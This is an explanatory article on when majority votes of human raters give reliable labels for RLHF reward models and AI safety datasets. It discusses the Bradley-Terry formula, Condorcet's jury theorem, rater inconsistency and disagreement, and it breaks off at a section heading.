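# When the majority vote of human raters gives reliable labels for training AI systems

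## How raters' votes become training feedback

Human raters supply much of the feedback that developers use to train and test AI systems. A rater may read a chatbot's reply and record whether it is harmful, or read two replies to the same question and pick the better one. Each reply or pair is called an item. Raters make mistakes and disagree with one another, so developers often show the same item to several people and store the answer that more than half of them gave, called the majority label. They hope that the group will judge more accurately than its typical member. It sometimes does, but a group can also be wrong almost unanimously if its members share a blind spot or have reasons to misreport what they saw.

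The best-known use of these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and a formula written by its designer, the reward function, scores the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that human feedback is appealing because this formula is hard to write: success is hard to define in many tasks, and learning programs end up with high scores for behaviour that nobody intended. For example, people can compare two answers to a medical question even though nobody has a formula for a good one. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons work so well in large part because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

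### From the rater's screen to the trained system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get mould off shower tiles, and the developer has the chatbot produce two replies. Reply A recommends scrubbing the tiles with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. Reply B recommends diluted bleach alone, with a window open. Mixing bleach and vinegar gives off chlorine gas, so reply A could put the user in hospital. But both replies read equally smoothly, and a rater who does not know the chemistry has little reason to suspect that reply A is dangerous.

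The rater sees the question with two replies side by side and marks a point on a scale. Lambert describes a common five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. In the projects he describes, developers then reduce the rating to which reply won before they train on it.

When several people rate the same pair of responses, someone has to decide how to combine their answers into one label, and a majority vote is only one option. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair independently on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three answers closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to a whole number.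 It dropped the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart, or if any rater had declared neither response valid. If three raters answer −1, −1 and 1, a majority vote would store the first response as the winner, but the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0, a tie. The team left ties out of reward-model training, so the model was not trained on some narrow wins that a majority vote would have kept.

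For the mould question, the stored record might hold the user's question, reply B as the chosen reply and reply A as the rejected one. Thousands of such records train the reward model, a second AI model that takes in a question and a reply and puts out one number, the score. The link between scores and votes is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling. Writing s(A) and s(B) for the two scores, and e for the constant 2.718:

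P(B preferred to A) = e^s(B) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(A) − s(B)))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 10 and 9. A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, a lead of 1 for reply B gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

For each record, the training program uses the formula to compute P, the probability that the current scores assign to the reply stored as the winner, and adjusts the reward model to raise it. It does this by minimising the sum of −ln P over all records. Suppose the model already scores reply B one point above reply A. If B is the stored winner, −ln P is 0.31 and the adjustment to the score gap is small. If a mistaken vote made A the stored winner, −ln P is 1.31, and the adjustment is nearly three times as large and in the wrong direction.

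The formula can represent disagreement among raters. If seven of ten prefer reply B, a lead of 0.85 for B reproduces that split. In the standard reading, the split is noise around one true score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that this treats raters as "interchangeable sensors of a single value system".

In the last stage the chatbot produces replies to new questions, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Raters need not read any of these replies. If they regularly approved fluent but dangerous advice when they labelled the pairs, such advice now earns high scores on questions they never saw. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the stored comparisons, which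 also come from raters' votes. Kaufmann and colleagues see renewed interest in this approach for language models.

### How many raters see each item

Reward models are often trained on comparisons that were each judged by one rater. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists one rater per prompt for two well-known public datasets: HH, with 169,352 comparisons of chatbot replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM, with 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people. Most comparisons in Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries, also have a single rater. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair, but *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one of the four answers, drawn at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection", and used the majority vote for evaluation.

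All of this describes public data. Lambert calls the collection of human preferences one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model whose makers released all the human preference data together with the methods behind it. Outsiders don't know how many people rate each item at the large companies. Everyone has a financial reason to use fewer raters, though, since three raters per item cost three times as much as one. *MER 2026* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between raters per item and number of items with two datasets in which raters choose the better description of the emotions in a video. One has 574 samples with majority labels, and the other has 2,096 with a single rater's label.

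Some teams do collect more votes on training data. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare pairs of long research reports, with at least three experts judging each pair, and recorded the majority's choice. They used these choices to train a model that writes grading criteria. The model receives a reward of +1 if its criteria rank the majority's preferred report higher and −1 if they do not. The team had removed weak reports beforehand because easy pairs teach the model little, which presumably left the experts with harder comparisons.

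For images, *HPSv3* (2025) uses far more raters, 9 to 19 per pair, and trains only on pairs where confidence across raters exceeded 95%. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset is meant to record how preferences differ between people, and reducing the answers to a majority label would discard that information.

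Safety labels, test sets and quality checks more often have several votes per item. DICES, a set of safety judgements on conversations with AI systems, has multiple raters per conversation. For the safety labels in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), two or more people independently judged 225 prompts, which let the team measure how consistent the judgements were. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts compared replies from a model before and after training, without knowing which was which, and their majority label served as a check on the result.

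Increasingly the thing under test is another AI system that does the bulk of the labelling. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 pairs of prompt and reply, and once a language model agreed with them well enough, it labelled the full corpus of 41,944. For *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), four students scored the harm in replies to 120 prompts on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared an automatic grader with the students' mean score. Human votes are few in such designs, but each one counts for more, because the check decides whether to trust the machine on everything else. (For the latest commercial models, Lambert notes, outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference data.)

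The number of raters also affects whether a vote produces a majority. Two raters who disagree produce none, and four can split two against two, as happens in MultiPref. Three always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, but if "tie" is also a permitted answer, each may choose a different one. For its test set, *MER 2026* used three raters for each of 1,000 samples, allowed ties, and kept only the 380 samples with consensus. Such a test set covers only cases on which people agree, so a model's accuracy on it may overstate its accuracy on the rest.

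### What a rater sees and what she reports

Suppose a rater is asked whether reply A, the one with bleach and vinegar, is harmful on its own. The answer is a matter of chemistry, so her vote can be right or wrong. Rater accuracy, written p, is the probability that a rater answers such a question correctly. If a rater judges 100 replies and gets 80 right, her estimated p is 0.8.

The rater's private signal is what her own look at the item suggests, before she thinks about other raters or pay. In this case, something about the bleach may or may not bother her. Even one person's impressions are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their own comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. The sample was small and the question was a matter of taste, but nobody else's opinion was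 involved.

A vote is informative if it reports the rater's private signal. Raters can have good reasons to vote otherwise. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the language model labelled 41,944 pairs, 3.66% of them as harmful. Suppose a rater knows that the replies she sees are harmful at that rate, her signal is right 80% of the time on harmful and harmless replies alike, and it indicates that this reply is harmful. Among 10,000 such replies, she would get a warning signal on about 293 of the 366 harmful ones and about 1,927 of the 9,634 harmless ones, so only 13% of warnings would be correct. If she alone decided the label and wanted the best chance of being right, she would vote "harmless" against her own signal.

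Theorists call a vote sincere when the rater votes as she would if the decision were hers alone, and strategic when she chooses it for its expected effect on her pay or on the result. For example, she may suspect that the bleach is dangerous but expect the other raters to miss it, and vote "harmless" because the developer pays raters for agreeing with each other.

Raters' errors are independent if, given the right answer, knowing that one rater made a mistake doesn't help predict whether another did. Suppose two raters each miss 20 of the same 100 harmful replies. If their errors are independent, the second rater misses about 4 of the 20 that the first missed, the same one-in-five rate as for the other 80. If she misses 15 of them, they have a shared error, meaning that something common to the raters or the replies is misleading both. For example, neither may have learned about chlorine gas,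 or both may have been following instructions to look for insults and weapons.

### The conditions behind a majority vote

Majority voting is well justified when raters are right more often than wrong, err independently, and report what they see. Under these conditions, if there are three or more equally accurate raters and their number is odd, the majority vote is more accurate than any one of them, according to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. All three conditions are hard to meet in actual labelling work.

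Raters must be right more often than wrong on harmful replies and on harmless ones separately. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If 3.66% of items are harmful, a rater who marks everything "harmless" is right 96% of the time but misses every harmful one, and a panel of such raters would unanimously mislabel every harmful reply. The condition can also fail on particular items even when raters are careful. If seven in ten raters do not know what bleach and vinegar produce, and vote accordingly, then p on reply A is 0.3, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

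Raters' votes are unlikely to be independent, because raters on one project usually read the same instructions and often work for the same contractor. Wang and colleagues noticed that answers from one contractor's raters clustered around clear preferences, while answers from another's clustered around a tie. They suspect that the first contractor had trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger judgements. The two groups also worked on different kinds of prompts, which may explain part of the difference. These results concern the strength of raters' preferences rather than their errors, but if a contractor's training can change how strongly a whole pool answers, it could plausibly also change which answer the pool gives.

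Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, lists several reasons a recorded choice can differ from what the person thinks: fatigue over a long session, the influence of mood or earlier examples, and strategic answers from raters who believe that certain patterns serve them better. Tired raters who click at random pull p towards one half, and more votes can make up for some of that. More votes help less against strategic answers, because strategy can move every rater in the same direction at once. If the developer pays raters for matching one another, each has a reason to give the answer she expects from the rest, so ten raters may vote "harmless" on the bleach reply even though they all have doubts.

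## Deciding whether the question has a right answer

Condorcet's theorem concerns how often a majority finds the right answer, so it applies only to questions that have one. Developers also ask raters questions that have no right answer, or that have one only because someone wrote a rule that defines it. What a developer learns when seven of ten raters vote "yes" depends on which kind of question they answered.

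"Does this code run?" is a question of fact, which the developer can check by running the code. If five raters each inspect 200 programs and their majority label matches the result for 176 of them, the majority's accuracy is 88%. The developer can compute each rater's accuracy, p, the same way and compare it with the majority's. Accuracy is still meaningful when checking every item is impractical, because each item has a right answer.

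Raters who judge whether a reply breaks a policy are applying a written standard to a case. Suppose the policy forbids instructions that produce a toxic gas. A reply that recommends cleaning mould with bleach and vinegar breaks it, and a rater who votes "no" has made a mistake. Suppose instead that the policy forbids "irresponsible safety advice", and a reply recommends diluted bleach and an open window but doesn't mention gloves. Two careful raters may disagree about this reply, and the policy doesn't settle which of them is right. The majority's accuracy is defined only for cases the policy settles, because the others have no right answer until someone with authority over the policy rules on them.

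"Which reply is better?" and "How harmful is this, from 0 to 100?" ask for a preference or a value judgment. If seven of ten raters prefer reply B, the developer has learned what most of these raters chose. Ten people from another country might choose reply A without either group having made an error. The developer could instead ask what most users in Kenya would choose. That question has a right answer, but the votes are then a survey sample, and their accuracy depends on how well the raters represent Kenyan users.

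A single item can involve several kinds of question. A rater may prefer a reply that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar because its tone is friendlier, without knowing that the mixture releases chlorine gas. She isn't mistaken to like the tone, but her overall choice rests on a factual error. If the developer separately asks whether following the advice would be dangerous, they can check that answer against the facts and treat her preference for the tone as a matter of taste.

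### What written guidelines do to agreement

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested how far instructions can get raters to apply a standard instead of their own opinions. One group of raters was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another group received detailed guidelines and the question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 for the personal question and 0.78 with the guidelines. It was 0.15 in a control group given little instruction, so the detail in the guidelines seems to have raised agreement.

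The agreement rates, 74% and 94%, look closer together. But a kappa of 0.20 at 74% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. A developer who looks only at the agreement rate can easily and wrongly conclude that the raters understood the question the same way.

High agreement doesn't show that raters apply the standard as its authors intended. To measure accuracy on a policy question, the developer needs the policy's authors to label a sample of items. It also helps to know which rule each rater had in mind, which most projects don't keep. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing the guidelines a rater relied on with each label. If three raters all vote "breaks the policy", but two cite the rule on medical advice and one cites the rule on chemicals, the developer can then see that they read the policy in two different ways.

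### Whether raters hold the opinions they report

For preference questions, a developer also has to ask whether the rater has a preference at all. Survey researchers have worried about this since 1964, when Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly random answers. They call such an answer a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no opinion and replies to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

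Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to raters. They place answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, with constructed preferences in between. Non-attitudes carry no information about what the rater values. Constructed preferences, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever catches her attention, carry some. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and when the wording changes. They also allow for measurement artefacts, where the rater misread the task or the scale.

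Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot replies. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings by 100 people of the same 150 prompts, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers used software to find items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if that person's scores differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

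For PRISM, the paper's main analysis gives 136 of 683 pairs (20%), but an appendix gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The paper doesn't clearly explain the difference, so the PRISM rate is best treated as unsettled.

In 44 of the PRISM pairs, one rater gave clearly different scores to the same model's identical replies to the same prompt. The researchers read these and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One rater scored a chatbot's polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer balanced or evasive. The classifications are the researchers' interpretations, and because they read only inconsistent cases, the counts don't show how common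 non-attitudes are among all ratings. PRISM's scores also apply to whole conversations, so what came before the greeting may explain some of the difference in its scores.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the team compared ratings for three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and another might have seen real differences between them.

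### How many majority labels changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. For this they used another measure, the inconsistency ratio. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and computed the variance of each rater's scores within a theme. They then divided it by the variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything she had rated. A ratio near 1 means her scores within a theme are about as scattered as a random selection of her scores.

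They then split the raters at the median ratio. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew panels of five from the more consistent half, from the less consistent half and from the whole pool. A panel's majority label, "harmful" or "not harmful", depended on whether most of its scores were above or below 50.

The appendix gives separate counts. Compared with panels from the whole pool, panels of more consistent raters changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of less consistent raters changed 11 (7.3%). Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to be the sum of the two. Only the 17 changes come from removing inconsistent raters, so that filter changed about one label in nine. The filter also removed half of all raters, although the paper's discussion describes this as "removing only the most inconsistent annotators". Removing a random half would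 probably also have changed some labels near an even split, so the 11.3% is hard to interpret without that comparison.

The inconsistency ratio may count a rater's distinctions between prompts on the same theme as inconsistency. Suppose a rater gives five privacy prompts scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because each request is more invasive than the last. If her scores across the whole dataset are equally spread out, her ratio is about 1, as though she had answered at random, even though she might give exactly the same scores next week. This could easily happen in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful.

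Even so, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes the labels stricter. A developer who filters raters to improve quality may be changing the safety standard without noticing. The team also could not predict a rater's ratio from her demographics, politics or psychological traits, so there is no obvious group of bad raters to screen out in advance.

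### Disagreement about where hate begins

When raters disagree about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive, it is hard to tell whether someone made an error or they have a real difference of opinion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 test posts with disagreement, 405 (42.6%) had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive", so the raters agreed that the content was unacceptable but disagreed about how bad it was.

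Muhumuza and colleagues think that raters use different thresholds when choosing labels. Their best evidence comes from the words that raters highlighted to justify their labels. In 58.2% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels for one of these boundary posts, more than half of the words that either rater highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This makes it unlikely that most of these raters overlooked the offending passage, but it doesn't rule out a careless choice of label after careful reading.

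The researchers acknowledge that three raters per post cannot separate noise from a real difference, since one rater may have misread the post in any two-to-one split. A simplified example with two labels shows why. Suppose first that every post has a right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong 20% of the time. Then suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 80% of potential raters have a threshold that makes the post hateful and 20% have one that makes it offensive. In both cases the chance that three raters split is

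3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.48.

An 80 to 20 split can arise because each rater errs at random 20% of the time or because raters have different settled thresholds. A majority label corrects errors in the first case and outvotes a minority in the second. Adding more raters wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because a hundred votes would split about 80 to 20 in both. Asking the same raters again would distinguish them, because raters who make random errors would repeat their answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while raters with settled thresholds would repeat it every time.

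### Keeping the disagreement or settling it

When a split does reflect settled views, a majority label can hide what one group thinks. Suppose a fifth of the rater pool belongs to a community that uses a certain slur affectionately, and everyone else reads it as hateful. If the developer draws three raters at random, members of the community form the majority on about 10% of such posts. With eleven raters, that falls to about 1%. Adding raters reduces the effect of random error, but here it also removes the minority reading from almost all the labels.

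A developer needs many votes per item and some information about the raters to see whose views the majority label reflects. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and recorded each rater's gender, age group and race or ethnicity. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104 judgements per conversation. Each conversation also has a safety expert's label, which five other experts checked.

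The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. The experts labeled 30% unsafe that the crowd labeled safe, and 4% safe that the crowd labeled unsafe. Whether the crowd was wrong in these cases depends on what the raters were asked to do. If their task was to apply a safety policy, the experts are the natural authority because they define the guidelines for raters, and the crowd missed about 105 unsafe conversations. If their task was to record what the public finds unsafe, the crowd's majority label is the answer, and the expert label is the opinion of one more group.

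The form mixed the two. It asked about "demonstrably false" theories, incitement to hatred and brand endorsements, and a "yes" to any question counted as a vote for "unsafe". A developer who wanted to know how accurate the majority was would do better to look at each question separately.

Demographic records are of limited help in explaining a vote. In PluriHarms, raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. But Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when they allowed traits to act in combination, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. They note that most of the variation in their data comes from the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Aroyo and colleagues had 104 raters per conversation and still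 say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design. Raters also disagree a lot about images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports a reliability between raters of only 0.24, based on 31,980 responses from 30 demographic groups to 1,000 pairs of prompt and image.

A reason to keep the individual votes is that they show which items raters disagree on and who was outvoted, which nobody can recover from a stored majority label. But somebody still has to decide whether a moderation system removes a post or leaves it up, and whether a chatbot answers a request or refuses. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) therefore recommends guidelines that encode one specific belief when the labels are for content moderation.

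These positions are compatible if the developer stores every vote and treats the final decision as a separate step. She can then set a policy for contested items, or train on the vote shares, and change her mind later without paying for new labels. Deciding who should write the standard is harder. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, note that the people affected by a system are usually not its raters and may have views on which labels it should use. Muhumuza and colleagues want raters from the communities that a post targets, but they warn that reading abuse aimed at one's own community takes a psychological toll. They therefore say the work should be voluntary, with fair pay and mental-health support.

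### Asking twice and rewriting the guideline

Before deciding what to do about a disagreement, a developer can investigate it, first by showing raters some of their earlier items again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a later session. In their example, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 judgements would need 500 more, which would cost $250.

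They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to estimate her consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. If a rater matches herself on 14 of 20 repeats, her true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%, which is weak evidence for dismissing her. But the same repeats, pooled across raters, show quite well whether the question gets stable answers.

Strong preferences are likely to be more stable than weak ones. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same reply in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The team therefore kept only the strong preferences for its reward model.

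Raters can also be consistent over time and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. But their agreement with each other on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They probably had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, and adding more raters wouldn't have removed the difference.

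Asking raters to explain their choices is a poorer test. In 200 trials, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the reply a participant had chosen for the one she had rejected, and some participants justified the swapped reply as though they had picked it. Raters' on-screen behaviour may be more informative. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who went back and forth between two replies at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the researchers take as a sign of indecision.

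The second step is to rewrite the guideline and give the same items to new raters, with a comparison group that gets the old version. For the reply that didn't mention gloves, the developer might replace "irresponsible safety advice" with "leaves out a precaution printed on the product's label". If agreement rises from 70% to 92%, the old wording probably caused the disagreement. If agreement barely changes, the raters' answers to the repeated items help explain why.

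| Same rater, asked again | New raters, clearer guideline | Likely source of the disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeats her answer | Disagreement falls | The standard was unclear | Relabel with the new guideline |
| Mostly repeats her answer | Disagreement remains | Different values or readings of the question | Keep the vote shares; let the policy's owner decide |
| Often changes her answer | Disagreement falls | The question was confusing | Relabel, then repeat some items again |
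| Often changes her answer | Disagreement remains | Carelessness, close calls or no real opinion | Simplify the question, allow "unsure", or drop the item |

A clearer guideline can also reduce disagreement by settling a question of values. If a developer adds a rule that every slur counts as hate speech, raters will agree more about affectionate uses, but only because she has overruled the people who use slurs that way. She should know that she has made this choice and be prepared to defend it.

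Neither test can detect a factual mistake that every rater makes. If ten raters don't know that mixing bleach and vinegar produces chlorine gas, they will all call the reply harmless today and again in three days.

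## Choosing the number of raters when their errors are independent

Suppose instead that each rater has her own chance of spotting the chlorine gas, and that the raters' errors are independent. The developer can then calculate how accurate the majority label will be for any number of raters, and decide how many to pay for.

The calculation rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states for questions with two possible answers, one of them right. The theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half. The majority's accuracy then rises from each odd group size to the next, and approaches 1 as the group grows.

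For n raters, where n is odd, the majority's accuracy is

P(majority correct) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n raters. With three raters at p = 0.7, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441 and all three with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so the majority is right with probability 0.784.

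| Rater accuracy p | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.379 |

To see why the last row falls while the others rise, suppose the developer adds two raters to a panel of n. The newcomers change the label in only two cases. If the right answer is one vote behind and both newcomers are right, they rescue it. If the right answer is one vote ahead and both are wrong, they spoil it. Writing m for (n − 1)/2, the two probabilities are

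rescue: C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × p

spoil: C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × (1 − p).

The probabilities of a rescue and a spoiling differ only in the last factor, so a rescue is more likely exactly when p is above one half. The gain from the two extra raters is the probability of a rescue minus that of a spoiling. At p = 0.7, the gain from going from three raters to five is 3 × 0.21² × 0.4 ≈ 0.053.

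A preference has no right answer in the ordinary sense, but the theorem can still apply. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) counts a label as correct if it matches the answer most of the whole rater pool would give. Under this definition, p can't fall below one half on any item. Extra votes make the label more likely to match the pool's majority view, whether or not that view is a good one.

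### Why raters near one half are expensive

Each added pair of raters reduces the majority vote's error rate by less than the pair before it. In large panels, adding two raters multiplies the remaining error by about 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a single rater is correct. This factor is 0.64 at p = 0.8, 0.84 at p = 0.7 and 0.96 at p = 0.6, so at p = 0.6 two more raters remove only about 4% of the remaining errors.

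If each rater is right with probability p, the number of raters needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/(p − ½)², so halving the distance between p and ½ roughly quadruples the number needed. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, a developer needs 7 raters at p = 0.8, about 15 at 0.7, about 65 at 0.6 and about 270 at 0.55. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a large collection of preference data for reward models, puts the cost of one annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. If every vote cost that much, a label with 95% accuracy would cost $1.50 to $10.50 with raters at p = 0.7 and $6.50 to $45.50 with raters at p = 0.6. It is often better to spend that money on training raters or rewriting the question.

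Raters whose accuracy, p, is near one half may be common in preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH, the public dataset of chatbot comparisons, are noisy. If every comparison had the same risk of error, p would be about 0.61. But the risk varies, according to the same paper, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

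Voting improves accuracy less than the table shows when some items are harder than others. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 0.7, but a majority of three reaches 0.972 on the first half and stays at 0.5 on the second. The average is 0.736, instead of the 0.784 expected if raters were 70% accurate on every item. As Dorner and Hardt point out, equal difficulty is the best case for the accuracy of a majority label. A developer who measures an average p in a pilot and looks it up in the table will usually overestimate how accurate the majority label is.

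### Raters of unequal accuracy

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out what happens with three raters whose accuracies are p − d, p and p + d. The majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³ + d²(2p − 1).

When three raters have accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their majority vote has an accuracy of 0.788. That is slightly better than the majority vote of three raters at 0.7, but worse than the best rater alone. With raters at 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75, the majority vote has an accuracy of 0.785, which is higher than that of any single rater. For raters at 0.7 − d, 0.7 and 0.7 + d, the majority vote is less accurate than the best rater once d exceeds about 0.087.

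A developer who can't tell which of the three raters is best should take the majority vote. If she picked one rater at random, she would be right 70% of the time, which is less often than the majority would be. If she can tell which raters are more accurate, she can give their votes more weight.

Adding weaker raters to a strong one can make the majority label much less accurate. If two raters with accuracy 0.6 join one with accuracy 0.9, the label's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.792, because the two sometimes outvote her when she is right. Two equally accurate newcomers would each need an accuracy above 0.75 to improve on her. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* (the book chapter, not the encyclopedia entry of the same title) that if each newcomer is less accurate than the last and accuracy falls fast enough towards one half, even a very large group can end up no more accurate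 than a coin flip.

They also report that larger groups are again more reliable if the group is drawn at random from a pool whose members are all right more often than wrong. This is closer to how labelling platforms work. When a developer draws each item's raters at random from a large pool, the probability that each vote is right equals the pool's average accuracy, so the table applies to that average even if a few raters are below one half. But if hiring many cheaper raters lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.7, the majority of five votes from the new pool is right less often (0.837) than the majority of three from the old one (0.896).

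### Ties and questions with several answers

An even number of raters can tie. If a coin flip settles ties, adding a rater to an odd-sized group doesn't make the label more accurate. When each rater is right 70% of the time, two raters give the right label 70% of the time, the same as one, and four give it 78.4% of the time, the same as three. The second rater is useful only if the developer has a better way to handle ties than a coin flip. Two such raters agree on 58% of items and are right on 84.5% of those, so the developer can keep these labels and treat the others as doubtful.

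Who is on each side of a tie can also matter. Suppose MultiPref's two experts are each right 80% of the time and its two crowdworkers are each right 65% of the time. When both experts disagree with both crowdworkers, the experts are right in about 82% of cases, while a coin toss would be right in only 50%.

Two raters can also talk before they answer. For *EditScore* (2025), annotators ranked five versions of an edited image and agreed on the ranking through discussion. One pair's rankings matched the majority vote of the full expert pool more than 97% of the time. Condorcet's formula doesn't explain this result, because the annotators discussed their answers and the figure measures agreement with other experts. But the result suggests that two careful people who compare reasons can sometimes replace a larger panel.

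When a question has more than two possible answers, voting can help even if p is below one half. List and Goodin proved in 2001 that the answer with the most votes is almost certain to be right in a very large group if raters vote independently and each is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose a post is hate speech, and each rater labels it "hate speech" with probability 0.45, "offensive" with probability 0.35 and "normal" with probability 0.20. With three raters and a random choice when all three differ, the label is right 48.8% of the time, compared with 45% for a single rater. On a yes-or-no question, three raters who are each right 45% of the time would produce the right label only 42.5% of the time.

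When raters choose among three or more labels, the most common answer may not have a majority. Seven raters can split three, two and two, so a developer who requires more than half the votes will leave some items without a label. And if raters chose "offensive" slightly more often than "hate speech" for items that are actually hate speech, adding raters would make the wrong label more likely to win.

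On an ordered scale, such as harm from 0 to 3, the developer can take the middle score instead of the most common one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Morreau that more raters make the middle score more accurate if fewer than half of them tend to score too high and fewer than half too low. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of giving the right score, a 35% chance of scoring too low and a 25% chance of scoring too high. The middle of three scores is then right 56% of the time, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

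### More votes per item or more items

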